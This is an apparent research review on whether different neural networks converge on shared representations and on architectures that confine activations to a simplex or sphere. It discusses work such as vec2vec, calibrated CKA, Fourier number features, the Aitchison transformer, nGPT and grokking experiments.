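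"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for convergence. The more tasks a representation has to solve, the fewer representations will work, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The paper also extends the word-statistics argument to pictures, for networks that, like word2vec, learn from which things occur together. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, the co-occurrence statistics would be the same for both, and so would the dot products between the learned vectors. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the proof covers only an idealised case.

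Only one of their experiments concerns the shape of a single concept. They arranged colours in three dimensions by how often pixels of those colours occurred close together in photographs, and also by how language models represent the colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour. This result is more useful for templates than the overlap of 0.16 because it gives a shape that somebody could copy.

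### Translating without paired examples

If two models arrange texts in the same way, it should be possible to match their clouds of points by shape alone. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, using embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They took a million vectors from each of two models, using different texts for each, so there were no matching pairs to learn from.

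The vec2vec method trains a network to translate vectors from one model's space into another's. For one part of the training loss, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that the second network can't distinguish. Other parts penalize the translator if translating a vector there and back doesn't return the original, or if translation changes the dot products between vectors.

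Jha and colleagues tested each translated vector by finding its nearest match among 8,192 real vectors from the target model. Across 20 source-target pairs formed from five models, the nearest match came from the right text in 82% to 100% of cases. Six of these pairs prove little, because they involve three models built on the same earlier model, BERT, and their vectors matched correctly at least 99% of the time without any translation. For the other 14 pairs, untranslated vectors almost never matched correctly, so the translator must have used structure that the two models' vectors share.

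Cosine similarity is a less reliable measure of success. In one case, the translated vectors had an average similarity of 0.83 to their targets, but so did the output of a baseline that matched almost no texts correctly.

A translator trained on search questions and Wikipedia answers did much worse on medical records, where accuracy was as low as 1% for one pair of models. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. And because the translator is a nonlinear network, it could bend one shape into another, although the penalty on dot products discourages this. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) instead aligns embedding spaces with linear transformations. These can stretch or skew a shape but can't turn a straight line into a curve, so success with a linear map is better evidence that the shapes match.

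### How much of the agreement is chance

As with the four seasons, chance can make CKA scores misleading. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that even unrelated activations get a positive score, which grows with the number of coordinates per input. Larger models are usually wider, so their scores rise even if their representations are no more similar. They also tend to be deeper. Researchers usually report the best score across all pairs of layers from the two models, so extra layers make a high score by chance more likely.

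Their correction is to shuffle the captions among the images, search all the layers again, and repeat this many times. If c is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the calibrated score is

(score − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if the result is negative. With c = 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

Calibration reduced the correlation between language models' ability and their CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85, because chance overlap depends on k and the number of inputs, not on the model's width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on neighbours but not on distances. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis and call the refined version "Aristotelian".

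*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing nearest-neighbour overlap with CKA changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores how far apart the neighbours are, whereas CKA is global and depends on distances. The paper introduces a global measure that links all of each model's points in the shortest possible network, then counts the links that two models share, regardless of length. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this score generally rose with model size, as nearest-neighbour overlap did. The models' agreement about which inputs are related therefore extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

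You et al. then gave a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. With the mildest setting, a 10% difference reduced the weight to 0.91, and the overall scores kept 83% to 86% of their value. With the next setting, the same difference reduced the weight to 0.39, and the scores kept 35% to 39%. Stricter settings must lower the scores, but the more important result is that larger models gradually lost their advantage over smaller ones as the settings became stricter. The percentages suggest that the lengths of shared links typically differ by something like 15% to 20%. A soft template could tolerate differences of that size, but the lengths would be a poor basis for fixing exact positions.

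### Vision models are the hard case

The Wikipedia test may also be too easy. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that the nearest neighbours among 1,024 images may not be very close. If the collection contains only a few cars, those will be a car's nearest neighbours in both models. In a much larger collection, the nearest neighbours in the vision model may be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language model may be captions that name the same make.

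When Koepke and colleagues expanded the collection to 15 million images, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection. Vision and language models therefore agree about broad categories but organise the details differently. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that, among the newest, those with higher scores on reasoning tests no longer agreed more with vision models.

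In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute much of that levelling-off to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption length doesn't explain the difference. This is a good answer to the claim that the trend has ended, but it doesn't address the objection about coarseness, because Herbst and colleagues again compared ten neighbours among 1,024 images. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the related point that similarity scores depend on the test inputs as well as on the models.

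Language models agree with each other much more than they agree with vision models, and agreement between language models matters more for a template that will be moved from one to another. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections. They also gave six language models detailed descriptions of images and ranked the distances between descriptions within each category. The rankings from different model families correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. On the Wikipedia captions, Herbst and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.5 between Qwen3-8B and a text-embedding model, compared with at most 0.14 between Qwen3-8B and a vision model.

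Even these scores reveal little about any one concept. In Koepke and colleagues' comparison of images with descriptions, three components carried 80% of the weight in CKA, so a circle of months in two other dimensions would hardly affect the result. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, reports that the number of dimensions used follows a similar pattern across the layers of six small language models, all of which use only 1% to 3% of the available dimensions. But two models could use the same number of dimensions and still arrange the months differently.

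Direct comparisons of concepts are more useful, and several exist. Models from different families place the months on a circle, and Tiblias and colleagues found that the same shape fitted dates or durations best in nearly all of the eight models they tested. These comparisons mostly involve transformers, but representations of numbers have been compared more broadly.

### The same number waves, but not the same geometry

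*Convergent Evolution* (April 2026) reports that representations of numbers contain waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in recurrent models such as Mamba, and in older word embeddings. But a probe can't always read a number's last digit from an embedding that has these waves.

For example, suppose a model gives each number a single coordinate, equal to its last digit plus twice the rest of the number, so 13 gets 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. The coordinate rises by 1 with each number, except at multiples of ten, where it drops by 7, so Fourier analysis finds a strong wave of period 10. Yet 5, 13 and 21 all have the coordinate 5, so a probe couldn't recover the last digit from the coordinate. The wave shows that the average coordinate differs between last digits, but a probe also needs numbers with the same last digit to lie close enough together that the groups for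 different digits don't overlap.

The researchers trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, in which each number from 0 to 999 was a single token. They then fitted linear probes to predict each number's last digit from its embedding. The scores below are 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect prediction, so 85 means about 87% of predictions were right. Muon and AdamW are optimisers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training.

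| Architecture | Waves present? | Last digit, trained with Muon | Last digit, trained with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 85 | 72 |
| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | Yes | 78 | 70 |
| Mamba-2 (recurrent) | Yes | 77 | 80 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | Yes | Not reported | About 0 |

The LSTM had a stronger wave of period 10 than the transformer, but its groups overlapped so much that the probe did no better than chance. Making the LSTM smaller did not change this, but adding residual connections like those in a transformer made the remainders readable with a probe. Word2vec was in between, with a score of 29. The better of the two optimisers depended on the architecture.

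Next, the researchers kept the transformer and changed the training text:

| Change to the text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| No more than eight numbers per sequence | 77 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72 |
| No more than one number per sequence | 45 |
| Context limited to 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers exchanged with those from other texts | 29 |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | About 0 |

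The waves survived every change, including the last, which destroyed all links between numbers and their surroundings. They require only that some numbers occur more often than others in a pattern that repeats every ten. The readable geometry depends on which words and other numbers appear near each number. It also affected how quickly the models later learned addition. The model trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on random numbers.

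The tokeniser mattered most for models trained only on addition. When numbers had up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three, probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. With sums up to 999, where each number was a single token, the waves varied with the optimiser and the random seed, and the probes failed. This is because longer sums require the model to calculate remainders after division by 1,000 (600 + 700 gives a final token of 300 and carries 1), while sums that fit in one token do not. This may also explain why Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2-XL formed no fast waves when they trained it from scratch on short sums.

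As in the experiments with FoNE, the useful periods depended on the number base. In base 15, the probes could read only the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the waves had arbitrary periods and the probes failed.

### Shared data or shared architecture

Most well-known language models are transformers trained on overlapping collections of web text. When Llama and Mistral form the same circle, the cause could be the shared data, the shared architecture, or both. Huh and colleagues add that researchers' shared preferences and the available hardware push models towards similar designs.

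Much of the evidence suggests that models arrive at the same geometry because of shared structure in their data. Symmetries in a corpus predict the geometry of the months and the chords, and very different networks formed the same belief geometry when trained on the same random process. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, show how shared structure in the data can lead separately trained models to similar representations. They invented pairs of languages in which several levels of rules turn abstract symbols into tokens. The two languages in a pair shared the upper-level rules but had different lower-level ones, so a sentence and its translation had the same abstract structure but different tokens.

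Doshi and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each of two languages. Translated sentences had similar neighbours in the two networks' middle layers, and the similarity grew with the number of levels the languages shared. This follows because an ideal predictor for such data infers the abstract symbols from the tokens, then works back down through the levels to predict the next token, so the shared information is most prominent in the middle. A template for an abstract concept may therefore suit the middle layers better than the first or last.

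They also found that two representations can place the same items near each other without using the same directions. A single network trained on both languages used the same directions for both only when the training text contained enough sentences that mixed the two.

*Convergent Evolution* provides the best evidence that architecture affects the geometry, since its LSTM and transformer learned from identical text. But LSTMs did form the belief disc in Riechers and colleagues' experiments, so they don't always fail at curved representations. The training objective also matters. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies networks that learn to predict the representation of one view of a scene or text from another view. It proves that two such networks, trained on different media, learn the same representation up to a rotation if both media depict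 the same world and the training pairs link the same states of that world. Next-token prediction has no such guarantee. A text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained to predict representations, agreed more closely with vision models than language models 660 times its size did.

The data seem to determine which shape a network could usefully learn, while the architecture, optimiser and objective determine whether it forms that shape clearly enough to be read. If so, a template should transfer fairly well between architectures trained on the same text with the same tokeniser. Changing the corpus, tokeniser or number base is more likely to make the template wrong. If architecture were the main cause, a circle found in transformers would be a guide only to other transformers. That would be a serious problem for templates, because imposing a hard constraint on a network already changes its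 architecture.

A network that lacks the circles, like the LSTM, might benefit from having them built in, or its later layers might be unable to use them. Comparing trained models can't settle this, because it doesn't test whether a network could reach the same geometry under a constraint. In *Convergent Evolution*, the waves and the readable remainders developed gradually during pretraining, so a constraint imposed from the first step would require a geometry that an ordinary transformer acquires only later. FoNE did train well with number circles built in, but only at the input and the read-out.

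## Networks whose activations are confined to a simplex

FoNE fixes a few coordinates and leaves the rest of the network unconstrained. The interpretability researcher Ronak Mehta has argued for a much stronger constraint, which would keep every activation inside a simplex. Mehta would rather build networks whose internal vectors have fixed reference points from the start than try to explain finished networks, as most interpretability research does.

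### The case for corners

If an activation can take any value, a reader who sees a 40 can compare it with other values but can't tell whether it is large, because another input might produce 400. If the activation has to stay between 0 and 1, the reader knows how far it is from its minimum and maximum. In principle this restriction loses no information, since the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 can be matched one-to-one with the real numbers.

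For vectors, the choice of shape matters more. A ball has a boundary, but every point on its surface looks like every other, so a reader would have to choose landmarks arbitrarily. Mehta therefore looks for a shape with separate corners. It should also be convex and have flat sides, which makes it easier to optimise over. The candidates compare as follows:

| Shape | Rule for the coordinates | Corners with 16 coordinates | Drawback, according to Mehta |
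|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Length at most 1 | None | All boundary points look alike |
| Cube | Each between −1 and 1 | 65,536 | Too many corners to interpret |
| l1 ball | Absolute values add up to at most 1 | 32 | Points between corners are hard to read |
| Simplex | None negative, sum exactly 1 | 16 | Hard to train |

The l1 ball, an octahedron in three dimensions, has a positive and a negative corner for each coordinate. Its weakness is that a coordinate at zero can easily drift to either side. In a simplex, zero is the lowest value a coordinate can take. The points where a given coordinate is zero form a face, which is itself a smaller simplex, so (0.6, 0.4, 0) is a mixture of only the first two corners.

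Ordinary networks have more special coordinates than the argument assumes. In theory, no coordinate of the residual stream should be special, but Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* presents evidence that some are, and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimiser, which rescales each coordinate's updates separately. Inside the feed-forward blocks, the neurons form a natural basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's dictionary.

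A simplex also doesn't determine what its corners stand for. Swapping two coordinates, along with the weights that write and read them, gives an equivalent network, so two training runs could assign the same concept to different corners. Researchers would still have to work out what each corner means, but they would have a finite list of corners to examine.

### Two ways to reach the simplex

A layer's raw output can be any list of numbers, so something has to move it onto the simplex. One option is to take the nearest point:

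pᵢ = max(xᵢ + δ, 0)

where δ is the one number that makes the results add up to 1. The other is the softmax, which attention already uses:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

For x = (1.2, 0.8, 0.1), δ is −0.5, and the methods give different points:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Nearest point | (0.70, 0.30, 0) |
| Softmax | (0.50, 0.33, 0.17) |
| Softmax after multiplying x by 5 | (0.88, 0.12, 0.004) |

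The nearest point can have exact zeros, which make faces useful to a reader. But finding δ requires sorting the coordinates, and the zeros block learning. For example, raising the third input from 0.1 to 0.2 doesn't change the result, so training receives no signal about that input. This may be one reason to look for maps that avoid the problem. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) reports that one such map converged better than projection-based methods, though the paper is motivated by problems in areas like robotics, not language.

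Softmax is cheaper to compute and easy to differentiate, but it never reaches a face or a corner. Mehta also points out that applying it repeatedly pulls every vector toward the uniform distribution. The example continues like this:

(0.50, 0.33, 0.17) → (0.39, 0.33, 0.28) → (0.35, 0.33, 0.32)

One softmax moves even the corner (1, 0, 0) of the simplex to (0.58, 0.21, 0.21). Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that softmax always reduces the distance between two inputs to half or less. The uniform distribution maps to itself, so applying softmax ten times reduces a point's distance from it to at most a thousandth of the original. In a real network, the weights between softmaxes can enlarge the differences again, but they have to counteract this shrinkage at every layer.

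The same property explains the vanishing gradients that Mehta lists as a serious obstacle to scaling. The derivative of an output p with respect to its own input is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. It is also small at the centre of a large simplex, at about 0.002 for a uniform distribution over 512 coordinates. Gradients therefore shrink both near the corners, where a reader would like the activations to be, and near the centre, where the softmax tends to push them.

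Multiplying the inputs by a number λ before the softmax sharpens its output, as the last row of the table shows. Nair's limit then becomes λ/2, which guarantees shrinkage only when λ is below 2. But near the centre of a simplex with n corners, softmax multiplies distances by λ/n. With 512 coordinates, λ would have to exceed 512 before softmax alone could move activations away from the centre, and a λ that large would make the gradients near the corners even smaller.

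### The SPAR networks

From February to May 2025, Mehta and a team in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, tried to build such networks. They used multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of feed-forward layers, and hoped that each corner would correspond to a relevant feature, so that activations could be read as feature probabilities. They tried four variants:

- **Stochastic weights.** Each column of a weight matrix is a probability distribution, so multiplying a point of the simplex by the matrix gives another point of the simplex.
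- **Rescaled ReLU.** The layer sets negative values to zero and divides the rest by their sum. For example, (1.2, 0.8, −0.5) becomes (0.6, 0.4, 0).
- **Dimension-rescaled ReLU.** The result is also scaled by the number of coordinates, presumably because 512 values that add up to 1 average only about 0.002.
- **Decaying scale.** The scale factor shrinks exponentially during training.

The stochastic matrix in the first variant can never increase the total difference between two inputs. For example, the points (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.6, 0) differ by 0.4 in total, so their outputs can differ by at most 0.4. Any sharpening has to come from another step. Mehta notes that for any given input and output, some stochastic matrix maps one to the other, but the same matrix is applied to every input.

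Rescaled ReLU avoids this problem and, unlike softmax, can produce exact zeros. It fails when every value is negative, because it would then have to divide by zero. The project also produced a way to encourage sparse activations, which is to reward longer vectors during training. The squared length of a vector on a simplex is 1 at a corner, 0.5 halfway between two corners, and 1/n at the centre, so the reward pushes activations toward the corners. This adds a soft constraint to the hard constraint of staying on the simplex.

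The team analysed training obstacles and interpretability metrics for every variant, but its public summary gives no figures for either. Mehta said that practical implementation "isn't easy" and that the loss of performance would take work to balance. Without a comparison with an ordinary network, we cannot tell how large that loss was or whether the corners came to represent anything.

### An earlier network with published results

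A language model built from probabilities had already appeared in 2023, for different reasons. Wu and Tu (2023), in *Probabilistic Transformer*, started from a statistical model of grammar. Each word has a hidden label, one of several hundred, and a link to another word in the sentence. The network's state for a word is a probability distribution over the labels, which makes it a point in a simplex. At every step, the network updates the state by

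new state = softmax(scores for the word itself + messages from other words)

This turned out to resemble a transformer closely, with the links acting as attention.

Wu and Tu encountered the drift toward uniformity and found ways to limit it. They multiplied the scores behind the distributions over links by the number of labels, because those distributions tended to flatten. They updated the links first, because updating everything at once made the distributions over labels almost identical after one step. Every step also includes the word's own scores, which preserves information about the word.

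They compared the design with ordinary transformers, averaging over five runs:

| Task | Measure | Transformer | Probabilistic Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in hidden words, Penn Treebank | Perplexity, lower is better | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| Filling in hidden words, BLLIP | Perplexity, lower is better | 101.9 | 123.2 |
| Tagging parts of speech, Penn Treebank | Accuracy | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| Finding names | F1 score, higher is better | 74.0 | 75.5 |
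| Five-way sentiment | Accuracy | 40.1% | 42.8% |

The probabilistic version usually had between a fifth and half as many parameters, so it did well on the smaller tasks. It was worst at predicting words, the task closest to what language models do, and it fell further behind on datasets of more than 100,000 sentences. The simplex may not be the cause, because the network also lacked feed-forward blocks, which Wu and Tu suspected hurt its performance, and it reused the same weights at every step. *Scaling Probabilistic Transformer via Efficient Cross-Scale Hyperparameter Transfer* (2026) reports that, with a better way of carrying training settings over to larger models, the design consistently beat BERT, Google's 2018 language model, at filling in hidden words and came close to the Universal Transformer, which also reuses its weights.

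The evidence on interpretability is less encouraging. Wu and Tu inspected the links between words and found that these links agreed only partly with human intuitions about grammar. A network can work entirely with probabilities and still assign them to categories that nobody recognises. Wu and Tu also got better results when they left out the last softmax and used the scores directly, which are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant.

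### The Aitchison transformer

A follow-up to the SPAR project uses logarithms throughout. It is a transformer whose residual stream always holds a point of the simplex, while attention and the feed-forward blocks work in other coordinates. These come from the statistician John Aitchison, who studied data made up of proportions. The centred log-ratio map (CLR) takes the logarithm of every coordinate and subtracts the average:

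clr(p)ᵢ = log pᵢ − (log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n

The results can be any numbers that add up to zero. Softmax reverses the map exactly, as *DFNN* (2025) explains in its treatment of Aitchison's geometry. Attention requires weighted averages of such vectors, and these also add up to zero, so they convert back to the simplex without projection.

The residual update adds vectors in log-ratio coordinates. Suppose the current state is (0.571, 0.286, 0.143) and a layer's output corresponds to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8):

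| | On the simplex | In log-ratio coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | (0.571, 0.286, 0.143) | (0.693, 0, −0.693) |
| Layer's output | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (−0.693, −0.693, 1.386) |
| New state | (0.286, 0.143, 0.571) | (0, −0.693, 0.693) |

Multiplying the two points on the simplex entry by entry and dividing by the total gives the same answer. A layer can leave the state unchanged by outputting zeros, which correspond to the uniform distribution. Converting back and forth loses nothing, so the state does not drift.

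However, CLR is undefined at the corners of the simplex, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data* (2023) states that CLR works only in the interior. In a triangle, raising one probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 and splitting the rest equally moves its CLR coordinate from 3.5 to 6.6, and the coordinate grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. The layers therefore work in an unbounded space with no fixed reference points, which Mehta wanted to avoid.

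The Aitchison transformer's constraint may restrict very little. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) proves that the raw scores a model feeds into a softmax, ignoring any constant added to all of them, form the same space as log-ratio coordinates. By the same reasoning, subtracting the average from an ordinary transformer's activation and applying softmax would give a point on a simplex. If the Aitchison transformer's layers receive only log-ratio coordinates, the constraint removes one dimension from its activations and otherwise leaves them as free as an ordinary transformer's. That should make it easier to train than the SPAR networks, but the constraint does not favor putting a concept at a corner.

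Something else would have to tie the corners to concepts. Mehta suggests using one coordinate per word in the vocabulary and starting the weights close to the identity matrix, so that each state begins as a mixture of words. Mehta acknowledges that the middle layers wouldn't automatically keep this meaning. Using one coordinate per word would also take a lot of computation, since Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 vocabulary entries and only 4,096 coordinates.

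The public code for the Aitchison transformer is one component of a larger private codebase. The accompanying description explains the design but reports no perplexity, comparison with an ordinary transformer, or interpretability results.

Large models have also used a constraint related to the simplex, applied to matrices. Mehta's matrix counterpart to the simplex is the Birkhoff polytope, the set of matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each add up to 1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes language models with several parallel residual streams, in which such matrices control how the streams mix from layer to layer. The constraint is meant to keep signals stable, and the activations themselves can lie anywhere. This is good evidence that a hard constraint of this family can work at scale, but it doesn't show whether activations on a simplex would be readable.

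### Coordinates as corners, hidden states as corners

The learned belief simplex occupies only part of the activation space, whereas in the SPAR and Aitchison designs the simplex is the whole space. In the Mess3 transformer, the learned simplex was a triangle in a plane within 64 dimensions, and its corners represented the three hidden states of the data source. Levinson likewise looked for triangles in Gemma-2-9B within the span of a few SAE directions. The simplex in the SPAR and Aitchison designs has one corner on each coordinate axis, so a 64-coordinate version would have 64 corners, regardless of the number of hidden states in the data.

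A belief triangle could fit inside a large simplex in countless positions. If the three hidden states were at three of the simplex's corners, a researcher could read the beliefs directly from the coordinates. If each state were instead a mixture of twenty coordinates, finding the triangle would take the same regression as in an unconstrained network.

The two also differ in how the network can compute with them. Shai and colleagues recovered beliefs as a linear function of the activations, whereas layers in the Aitchison transformer receive logarithms of probabilities. Logarithms suit one half of belief updating, because Bayes' rule is addition in log-ratio coordinates. But the hidden state of Mess3 can also change between tokens, so the update must add up probabilities from different states, which is not linear in their logarithms. The Aitchison design would make it easy to accumulate evidence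 about something fixed, such as the language of a document, and harder to track something that changes.

Mess3 would be an easy first test for both designs, because the correct belief is known for every input. A researcher could train a simplex network on it and check whether three coordinates match the three hidden states. The public descriptions of the two projects don't mention such a test.

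## Networks whose activations are confined to a sphere

Mehta preferred the simplex because a sphere has no corners for a reader to use as reference points. But a sphere is much easier to train on, and it has worked well in large language models. In small networks, it has also provided the most direct test of what happens when an imposed geometry doesn't suit the task.

### A layer as a step on the sphere

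*nGPT* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the normalised transformer, which keeps both its activations and every vector in its weight matrices at length one, including those in the embedding table and the read-out. The weights are rescaled after each training step. The dot product of an activation and a weight vector is therefore their cosine similarity, which is always between −1 and 1.

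Each block outputs a point on the sphere, and the activation moves part of the way towards it. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), the block outputs (0, 1), and the step size is 0.25. A straight step leads to (0.75, 0.25), which lies inside the sphere. Dividing this by its length, 0.79, gives (0.95, 0.32), a point on the sphere about 18° from the start. The network learns a separate step size for every coordinate. On average, activations moved 20% to 25% of the way to the outputs of attention blocks, and 32% to 37% of the way to those of feed-forward blocks.

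The bounded products would prevent confident predictions at the read-out. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even a score of 1 for the right token and −1 for all the others would give the right token a probability of only 0.02%. nGPT therefore multiplies the scores by learned numbers, which averaged about 61 in a model with half a billion parameters. This lets predictions be as sharp as needed even though the length of the activations is fixed. Other learned scales serve a similar purpose inside the attention and feed-forward blocks.

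In models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, nGPT matched the loss of an ordinary transformer with about 4 times fewer training tokens at a context length of 1,000 tokens, 10 times fewer at 4,000 and 20 times fewer at 8,000. Each training step took longer, however. At 4,000 tokens it took 80% longer, so the reduction in training time was less than sixfold. nGPT showed a similar advantage on standard language tasks.

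### Half the tokens at 30 billion parameters

In August 2026, Loshchilov and Ginsburg tried nGPT on a more modern design, which mixes attention with recurrent Mamba-2 layers and uses only some of its parameters for each token. They trained six sizes, including these three:

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Validation loss, ordinary | Validation loss, nGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 billion | 1.644 | 1.588 |
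| 7 billion | 310 billion | 1.368 | 1.331 |
| 30 billion | 1,000 billion | 1.211 | 1.175 |

The saving of about half the training tokens was measured on the largest model, where nGPT had an overhead of about 6%. nGPT's loss was 2.6% to 3.4% lower at every model size, with no sign of the advantage disappearing in larger models. The token saving is much smaller than the one from 2024, and it is unclear why because the architecture, data and training recipe had all changed.

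The two versions had the same underlying architecture and trained on the same number of tokens, but their training recipes differed, and another team supplied the ordinary models' results and recommended settings. Loshchilov and Ginsburg tested some parts of nGPT's recipe separately. One adjustment to how the optimiser treats weights with tiny gradients saved 15% to 20% of the tokens in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and adding noise to the weights lowered the loss by at most 0.1%. They did not train an ordinary model with the new recipe, which would have shown how much the sphere itself contributes. They report only losses, so the benchmark results still come from the much smaller models of 2024.

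Even so, confining activations to a sphere does not visibly reduce capability at this scale, whereas reserving coordinates or splitting the residual stream made predictions measurably worse in small models. One likely reason is that an ordinary transformer already rescales each activation to a standard length before a block processes it, so its blocks work mostly from the activation's direction, which the sphere leaves free. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a tighter constraint, such as a simplex with a concept at each corner, would do as little harm.

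The nGPT studies also provide little evidence about whether confining activations to a sphere makes them easier to interpret, because neither study looked for features or tried to steer the model. The 30-billion-parameter model has activations with 2,048 coordinates, and fixing their length leaves 2,047 dimensions free. As the clock example showed, a sphere doesn't determine where a concept is represented. The learned step sizes do show how much each block contributes to each coordinate, which makes the model slightly easier to interpret.

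In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) measured how evenly variance inside the feed-forward blocks was spread across directions. On a scale where 0 means perfectly even, GPT-2 scored about 0.7 and nGPT about 0.4. With the same type of feed-forward block, perplexity was 14.05 for GPT-2 and 13.60 for nGPT. The more even spread suggests that nGPT wastes less of its width, but it doesn't make individual directions easier to interpret. They also compared two ways of normalising the feed-forward weights in a 250-million-parameter Llama-style model. Fixing the lengths of the weight vectors gave a perplexity of 26.5, while learning those lengths gave 24.3, so a spherical constraint doesn't always help, at least when applied to weights.

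### Removing the delay before generalisation

Small networks trained on arithmetic tables often fit all their training examples early but stay near chance on new ones, sometimes for tens of thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). Then their accuracy on new examples rises to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delay grokking. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) tested whether confining activations to a sphere would shorten it.

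The first task was addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network had one layer and 128-dimensional activations, and it trained on a random 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers. The spherical version divided the activation by its length after each block, used read-out directions of length one, and multiplied the scores by a fixed 10. Unlike nGPT, it had no learned step sizes or scales.

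The table gives the average number of epochs before the network generalised. LayerNorm and RMSNorm, the usual ways of rescaling activations, still let the residual stream vectors vary in length.

| Task | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | Sphere, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, learning rate 0.0001 | 54,160 | 51,240 | 2,480 |
| Addition, learning rate 0.0006 | 7,800 | 7,300 | 820 |
| Multiplication | 28,220 | 31,360 | 2,200 |

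All ten random seeds succeeded in every condition. On the sphere, training and test accuracy rose together from the start, so there was no separate period of memorising. The gain fell from about 22-fold to 10-fold when the learning rate was higher.

Both tasks can be represented as rotations of a circle. Adding a number modulo 113 is a rotation, and so is multiplying by any number except zero, if the nonzero numbers are placed around the circle in a suitable order. Modulo 7, for instance, one such order is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, which are successive powers of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, a network can add their positions in that list, 2 and 3 (counting from zero), and read off the number at position 5. That number is 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7.

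The spherical networks did use such circles. When Yildirim kept only the five strongest waves in their outputs, accuracy on addition stayed above 99%. Without weight decay, a single wave explained up to 63% of the variance in the spherical networks' feed-forward activations, compared with about 54% in the ordinary network. With weight decay, a single wave explained at most 29% in the spherical networks. The constraint alone therefore doesn't guarantee a clean circle, even on a task that can be solved with circles.

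Yildirim also removed the delay in the LayerNorm network by replacing its attention with a plain average over the tokens. This restriction suits addition for a different reason, namely that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter.

### Permutations need more than circles

Yildirim then used a task where the order of the inputs does matter. A permutation of five items is a way of rearranging them, and the 120 permutations form a group called S5. The network takes two of them as input and has to output the result of applying one after the other. With three letters, swapping the first two and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, whereas the opposite order gives CAB.

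Rotations of a circle give the same result in either order, so a network that represented permutations only as rotations of circles could preserve only whether each permutation takes an even or an odd number of swaps. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes how a network can use matrices instead. Each permutation of five items corresponds to a five-by-five matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere, and multiplying two of these matrices composes their permutations. This representation can be reduced to four dimensions, and S5, the group of all permutations of five items, has others with four, five and six dimensions.

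*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) describes the solution in terms of cosets, which are sets of permutations. For example, grouping the 120 permutations of five items by their first item gives five cosets of 24. In one trained network, the inputs to a neuron were nearly constant within each coset of a 20-member subgroup, so the neuron responded to a few discrete categories. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) connects cosets to representations by matching the basic four-dimensional representation to five vectors, one for each of five cosets, that point to the corners of a four-dimensional simplex.

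All the models failed on S5 at the earlier learning rates, so Yildirim raised the rate to 0.001 and trained for up to 100,000 epochs. Eight of ten LayerNorm networks and eight of ten RMSNorm networks then generalised, after about 39,000 epochs on average. The 20 spherical networks, half trained with weight decay and half without, reached 100% accuracy on the training examples, but none generalised. Spherical networks also failed to generalise when Yildirim averaged the tokens, staying below 4% accuracy on new examples, while ordinary networks peaked at over 99%.

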